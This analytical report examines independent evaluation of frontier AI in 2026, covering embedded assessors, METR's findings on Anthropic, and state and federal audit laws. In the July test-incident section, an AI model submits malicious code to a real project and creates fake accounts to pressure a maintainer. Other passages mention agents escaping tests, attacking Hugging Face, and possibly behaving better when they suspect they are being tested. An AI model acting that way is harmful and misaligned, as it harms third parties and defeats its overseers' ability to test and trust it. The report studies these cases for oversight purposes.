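OpenAI's narrower scopes led to complaints that it had broken the promise of employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but thinks it may well have satisfied the weaker White House accord.

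One advantage of a narrow scope is that the assessor knows what question it must answer. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or OpenAI's control over them. It will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the smaller job of reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly).

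*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. For a working jailbreak this is ordinary good practice, because early publication would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that the company's risk estimate is too low, because attackers could not exploit that finding and customers may be relying on the estimate in the meantime.

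The assessors differ more in who pays them than in how much access they get. METR took no money from Anthropic for its work there in the autumn, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Accenture, a for-profit consulting company, is setting up an evaluation practice with Anthropic. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites their deal as a case in which a developer commissions and pays for its own evaluation. Accenture and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

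Kalkar and colleagues object to the unpaid arrangements too, because the developer still decides who gets access and what they may examine. Their own organisations work on AI evaluation and might gain from a system that gave developers less control, but the objection is sound. The Gujarat experiment stopped factories from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them. METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next assessment even if it never charges for the work.

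Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Both work on site and have access to company documents, but a bank examiner's agency can demand records and punish the bank. METR can only publish its findings, and no law requires Anthropic to keep the team.

### METR's November reports

METR soon had to decide whether to contradict its host, Anthropic. From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team saw internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have the full employee-like access announced in October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

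METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period.

That figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

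On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public statements from August. Anthropic had written in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

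Anthropic's sentence was accurate but misleading, because nobody can measure the speed of research finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean 1.5. The two organisations hardly disagreed about the measurement, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. They disagreed about the implication, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

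METR had criticised Anthropic before. In its May review of the company's February risk report (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since.

This is a fairly good record of independence, and METR could not have built it without private documents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November finding also went against what METR's team had expected, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

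The public could not follow most of METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. It could redact anything not already public from this assessment, although in October it had announced that it would redact only narrow categories of information.

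The amount of redaction increased with METR's access. After a pilot with four companies in the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) noted few important redactions. On 20 October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported none, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. An evaluator with little access learns few secrets that would need redacting, so a report without redactions can be less informative than a heavily redacted one.

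Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since anyone worried about how fast AI is improving should not want a safety report to teach other companies how to speed up. But a second reading is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert who read it might have reached a different figure.

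On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic's agreement is weak confirmation, because its chief executive had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and the finding supported him.

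Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena could get the evidence to a second reader without making it public. CAISSI might have been the natural choice, but the public would have difficulty learning what it concluded.

### The July test incident

In July, one of UK AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, with live internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counts this among three major cases in which AI agents got out of a test environment and acted without permission. The institute says no harm resulted.

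In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), UK AISI tested whether the model had attacked because it took the project for part of the exercise. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When they asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. The model could therefore apparently identify the harm and still carry out the attack.

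The replay does not completely rule out the first explanation, because a model may not believe what a prompt tells it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test. It would help to count attacks separately in the runs where a model did not mention being tested, though a model might suspect a test without saying so.

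Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's analysis and Anthropic's therefore agree that the model behaved badly and that the test setup was not the whole cause. They differ mainly in approach. UK AISI varied the conditions to see what changed the behaviour, while Anthropic judged how serious it was. Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test, so its harsh verdict on its own model is fairly persuasive. UK AISI had the opposite interest, which is a reason to prefer its replay results to any general opinion about who was at fault.

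Switching off safeguards is a normal way to find out what a model can do, but UK AISI made a serious mistake by running a hacking test with safeguards off while the model could reach the open internet. UK AISI advises others on containing dangerous models, and its failure to contain one makes it somewhat less credible on that subject. The incident gives little reason to doubt its measurements of hacking ability.

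The institute published an incident report and investigated the cause. By contrast, Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. There is no sign that the White House held back models in September because of the July incident, since the official who defended the policy mentioned only the companies' nationality.

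By the end of August METR, another evaluator, had done a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. It also published a brief investigation of a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had not built those agents or run the test they escaped from, whereas the two October analyses of the British incident came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model.

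## Laws that license private evaluators, and whether findings change anything, 2026

METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. In 2026 several American states began to give private evaluators a legal role. Some of these laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

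Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67 per cent of American respondents had a positive impression of independent verification organisations (IVOs). But Fathom, the group behind the survey, campaigns for IVOs, and the respondents had never seen one at work.

The table compares four state laws with a federal bill as it stood in July.

| | Status | Who approves the assessor | Who must undergo assessment | Who pays | What a finding can lead to |
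|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | The assessed company may | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Law since 9 September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | The same agency registers auditors | Nobody | The assessed company may | A report to the company |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | Probably the company | Help for the company in civil cases |
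| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from January 2028 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, yearly | The developer | A public summary, a report to the state and possible fines |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | In committee; since revised | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Probably the developer | A possible emergency order |

### Voluntary checks in California and Connecticut

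The final text of California's IVO law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how evaluators can apply, what they must show, and how they can lose their designation. The deadline binds only the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues treat it as a deadline for the IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rule prevents developers from openly paying for a favorable result, but a developer that dislikes a result can still hire a different evaluator next time.

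Under earlier versions of SB 813, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The much weaker final version makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

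Legislators were probably wise to drop the presumption, since developers could have shopped for a lenient certifier, as banks once shopped for credit ratings. But the weaker rule gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

Under California's second law, anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI systems for compliance with state law must register with the agency from 2029. Auditors must describe their methods and pay a fee, but the agency does not have to test their competence before registering them. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not judge their own work, or seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

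AB 1405 includes a form of deemed status, under which licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting the law's independence rules. All auditors must report to the company what they could not examine and any important gaps in their access, but the law does not require anyone to publish the result.

Connecticut's pilot covers up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), which will assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Companies volunteer for assessment, and those that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

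### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

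*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the clause that requires a developer to hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor can therefore find that a developer follows its framework without finding that the framework is adequate. College accreditors could similarly meet the US Education Department's requirements by enforcing standards that were too low.

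The developer picks its own auditor without state approval. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent", though the developer pays for the audit. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and sends the audit to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

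Illinois may end up relying on audits done under federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state will list federal rules at least as strict as its own, and that following those rules can satisfy the state's requirements. This would spare developers from undergoing two similar audits a year, but it would also remove a possible second opinion.

### The federal bill

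Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would assess the largest developers every six months.

These IVOs would have a broader job than the Illinois auditors. King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, says they would judge whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July text would have overridden new state rules on auditing, which could have ended the Illinois audits before they began. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December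 2026) reports that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards. The bill has not become law.

An earlier draft from June would have protected independent verification organizations (IVOs) from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Evaluators might welcome this, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But under such a rule, the women with faulty PIP breast implants could not have sued the certifier for negligence.

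### A state tester with legal powers in Europe

The EU combines private evaluators with a government office that can run its own tests. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole EU. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already on the market, or if they search and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

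The code also asks companies to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find, though the companies still choose their evaluators.

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a model without an invitation from the company when the company's documents do not show whether it is complying, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand access, including to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

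A legal right to test a model is of limited use without good tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. They give the AI Office as an example of a participant that ran tests others had designed. The office could still catch a developer or evaluator who had run a test badly, but it would be less likely to catch a fault in the test itself. Kenya's institute had the opposite problem in 2025, when its researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing but apparently ran no models themselves.

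### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

On 18 November Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which tries to measure how companies and governments respond to evaluators. They worked in several stages:

1. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.
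2. They picked out 211 adverse findings. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks.
3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had fixed in advance, which 179 findings met.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a proportionate public response from the company. It had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

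They found no such response in 154 of the 179 cases (86 per cent). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Using the developers' own frameworks was a good choice, because a company cannot easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy treats as serious. But the Belfer test for a response is strict. Anthropic's reply to Amazon's bypass of Fable would pass, because Anthropic described the new classifier and tied it to Amazon's report. If Anthropic had quietly included the same classifier in its next update, users would have been just as safe, but the change would not have counted as a response.

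Companies have reasons to fix problems quietly. A detailed description of a repair can help attackers find the original flaw, and some companies would rather not publicize that outsiders found a problem. A company may also fix a problem in its next model without crediting a report, or have good reason to think the evaluator was wrong. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from August 2026. The 86 per cent is therefore not the share of dangers that companies ignored.

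If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 25 + 77 = 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent, but outsiders could still have confirmed only 25. The study is therefore better evidence of what the public can verify than of how companies behave. Even a public response would not show that the repair had worked unless someone retested the model.

For most of the period, few governments had any clear power to act on an AI evaluation, which makes the single case of binding action less surprising. More governments now have that power, so repeating the study in two or three years would show whether it makes a difference.

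Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs, energy and transport. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. An easy first step would be to require developers to answer every serious finding publicly by a fixed date, even if they answer that the evaluator is mistaken. Developers could leave out details that would help attackers.

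### A design for settling disputes

Neither of California's laws contains a procedure for deciding between two assessors who contradict each other. Kalkar and colleagues propose one as part of a larger system:

1. Companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. An administrator whom the companies do not control chooses an IVO for each job and pays it for completing the work, whatever it finds. A company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but cannot choose its own.
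2. Before testing, the IVO records its question, its methods, the exact version of the system and the evidence it needs.
3. If the company refuses to hand over some of that evidence, it must suggest an alternative. If the two still disagree, an arbitration body makes a final and binding decision.
4. The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid result.
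5. If the company disputes a technical finding, a panel of one or more other IVOs reviews it. The fund's administrator chooses the panel and pays it from a reserve that neither the companies nor the first IVO can block.
6. Regulators, courts and customers decide what to do about the findings. Any dispute that remains stays on the record.

Like the Gujarat experiment, the pooled fund takes the job of choosing and paying auditors away from the companies being audited. The body that designates IVOs would also check some of their completed work, as validation surveys once did for hospital accreditors.

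Letting an IVO report "insufficient evidence" removes a reward for withholding records. Suppose an IVO needs to check ten safeguards, but the company withholds the records for four. If the IVO can only pass or fail the system and finds nothing wrong with the other six, it may feel obliged to pass it. With the third option, it can pass six safeguards and report that it could not assess four. An IVO could misuse this option to avoid an awkward "fail", so Kalkar and colleagues require it to give reasons, as for any other finding.

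Building this system would take years because the fund, its administrator and most of the other bodies do not exist yet, and there is no agreed way to certify evaluators. The review panel would consist of IVOs that follow the same standards as the IVO that ran the original test. They may catch a careless test, but if the standard method is faulty, they may all make the same mistake.

### How far an auditor had to trust the company

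Assessors may also disagree because one saw more than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can see how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
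| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best anyone in AI was achieving. They want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major update. This would prevent some apparent disagreements between assessors who had actually tested different versions of a model.

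The levels are more useful for judging reports that a system is safe than reports that it is dangerous, because limited access mainly weakens a finding of no problems. If someone had jailbroken a model using an ordinary customer account, a clean AAL-2 report on the model's safeguards would not disprove that result.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit based on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under standards that the government approves. Such a body could punish repeated bad work, but it would probably act too late to help a government that has to decide within a week whether to withdraw an AI model.

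### One conflict under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028 a developer has promised, in its published framework, that its safeguards will stop at least 95 per cent of dangerous hacking requests. A licensed private evaluator tries 100 such requests and gets three past the safeguards. CAISSI, the government's testing centre, tries the same 100 and gets 12 through. The evaluator concludes that the developer has kept its promise, but CAISSI disagrees. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if both had run the test the same way.

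In Illinois, the developer could hire this evaluator as its auditor and publish a favourable summary. The Attorney General might never hear of CAISSI's result, because CAISSI may not publish it. If the Attorney General found out and took the developer to court, the two testers could explain their methods to a judge. The judge would rule only on whether the developer had broken the law, and the penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue. The model could stay on sale in the meantime. If the developer had promised only "strong safeguards", without a number, the Attorney General might have no case.

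Under the July version of the FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could take the model offline only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Twelve successful requests out of 100 might not meet that test, in which case both findings would stand. If the secretary did issue an order, it would settle the outcome without necessarily showing the public who was right, as in the Fable dispute. The evaluator might also hesitate to contradict testers in the department that licensed it, particularly if the department could decline to renew its licence.

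**In the system that Kalkar and colleagues propose**, CAISSI's result could prompt a retest, because the fund sets aside money for repeating evaluations when new evidence justifies it. Suppose the review panel discovers that the evaluator made five attempts at each request and CAISSI made 20. If every five attempts have a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, 20 attempts have a chance of

1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.11, or about 11 per cent.

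CAISSI's 12 successes are close to what the evaluator should have expected with 20 attempts. Both testers measured correctly, and the developer's promise did not specify how many attempts the safeguards had to withstand.

The panel would have explained the conflicting measurements, which the Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill probably would not do. The testers could still disagree about whether real attackers would try 20 times, and Kalkar and colleagues deliberately leave regulators and courts to decide whether an 11 per cent failure rate is acceptable. Their arbitration body settles disputes between companies and IVOs, and probably could not make a federal agency reveal a classified test. If CAISSI refused to share its method, the panel might never learn about the 20 attempts.

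### Capture, shared outlook and everyday harms

Critics worry that developers will gain influence over the people who judge them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 safety documents that developers published with their models. Developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

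Requiring audits by law would bring in more evaluators, but it could also make them more dependent on developers. An evaluator now funded by donations might come to rely on audit fees from developers, which the Illinois law allows. A pooled fund would reduce this risk. California gives AI companies another route for influence, because their engineers must sit on the working groups that advise on the state's IVO criteria. The engineers know how the systems work, and the groups must also include safety experts, but the companies will be helping to decide how evaluators judge their products.

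Evaluators may also share a point of view. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk.

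The research on evaluators comes from a small circle too. Casper co-wrote the Belfer study, the paper by Charnock and colleagues on access, and *Frontier AI Auditing*. All three favour a stronger role for outside evaluators, but they are not independent opinions. The auditing paper's other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might get more work if governments followed the paper's advice. They also include people from the Foundation for American Innovation and the Abundance Institute, so the circle is not politically uniform.

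Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, suggests separating testing from advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses without a mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire them and decide what they test. This might answer the political attacks, but the credit rating agencies were also ordinary businesses without a mission, and their mortgage ratings were still inaccurate. Leicht's plan depends on someone other than the developer hiring the evaluators.

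A shared outlook also matters less for some findings than for others. An evaluator who fears AI may choose frightening tests and read too much into the results, but anyone with access can check whether a jailbreak works. METR has repeatedly accepted that the catastrophic risk from current models was low, which is evidence against the charge that its views dictate its conclusions.

Kalkar and colleagues also object that the new rules concentrate on catastrophe. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill both do. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI system that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants would fall far below that threshold.

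Defenders of limiting IVOs to catastrophic risks can reply that other laws already cover unfair hiring, while few regulators are equipped to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, which supports this view. But evaluators who judge only catastrophic risks will have few outcomes to compare with their predictions. If an IVO also predicted how often a hiring system would make mistakes, anyone could check that prediction within a year.
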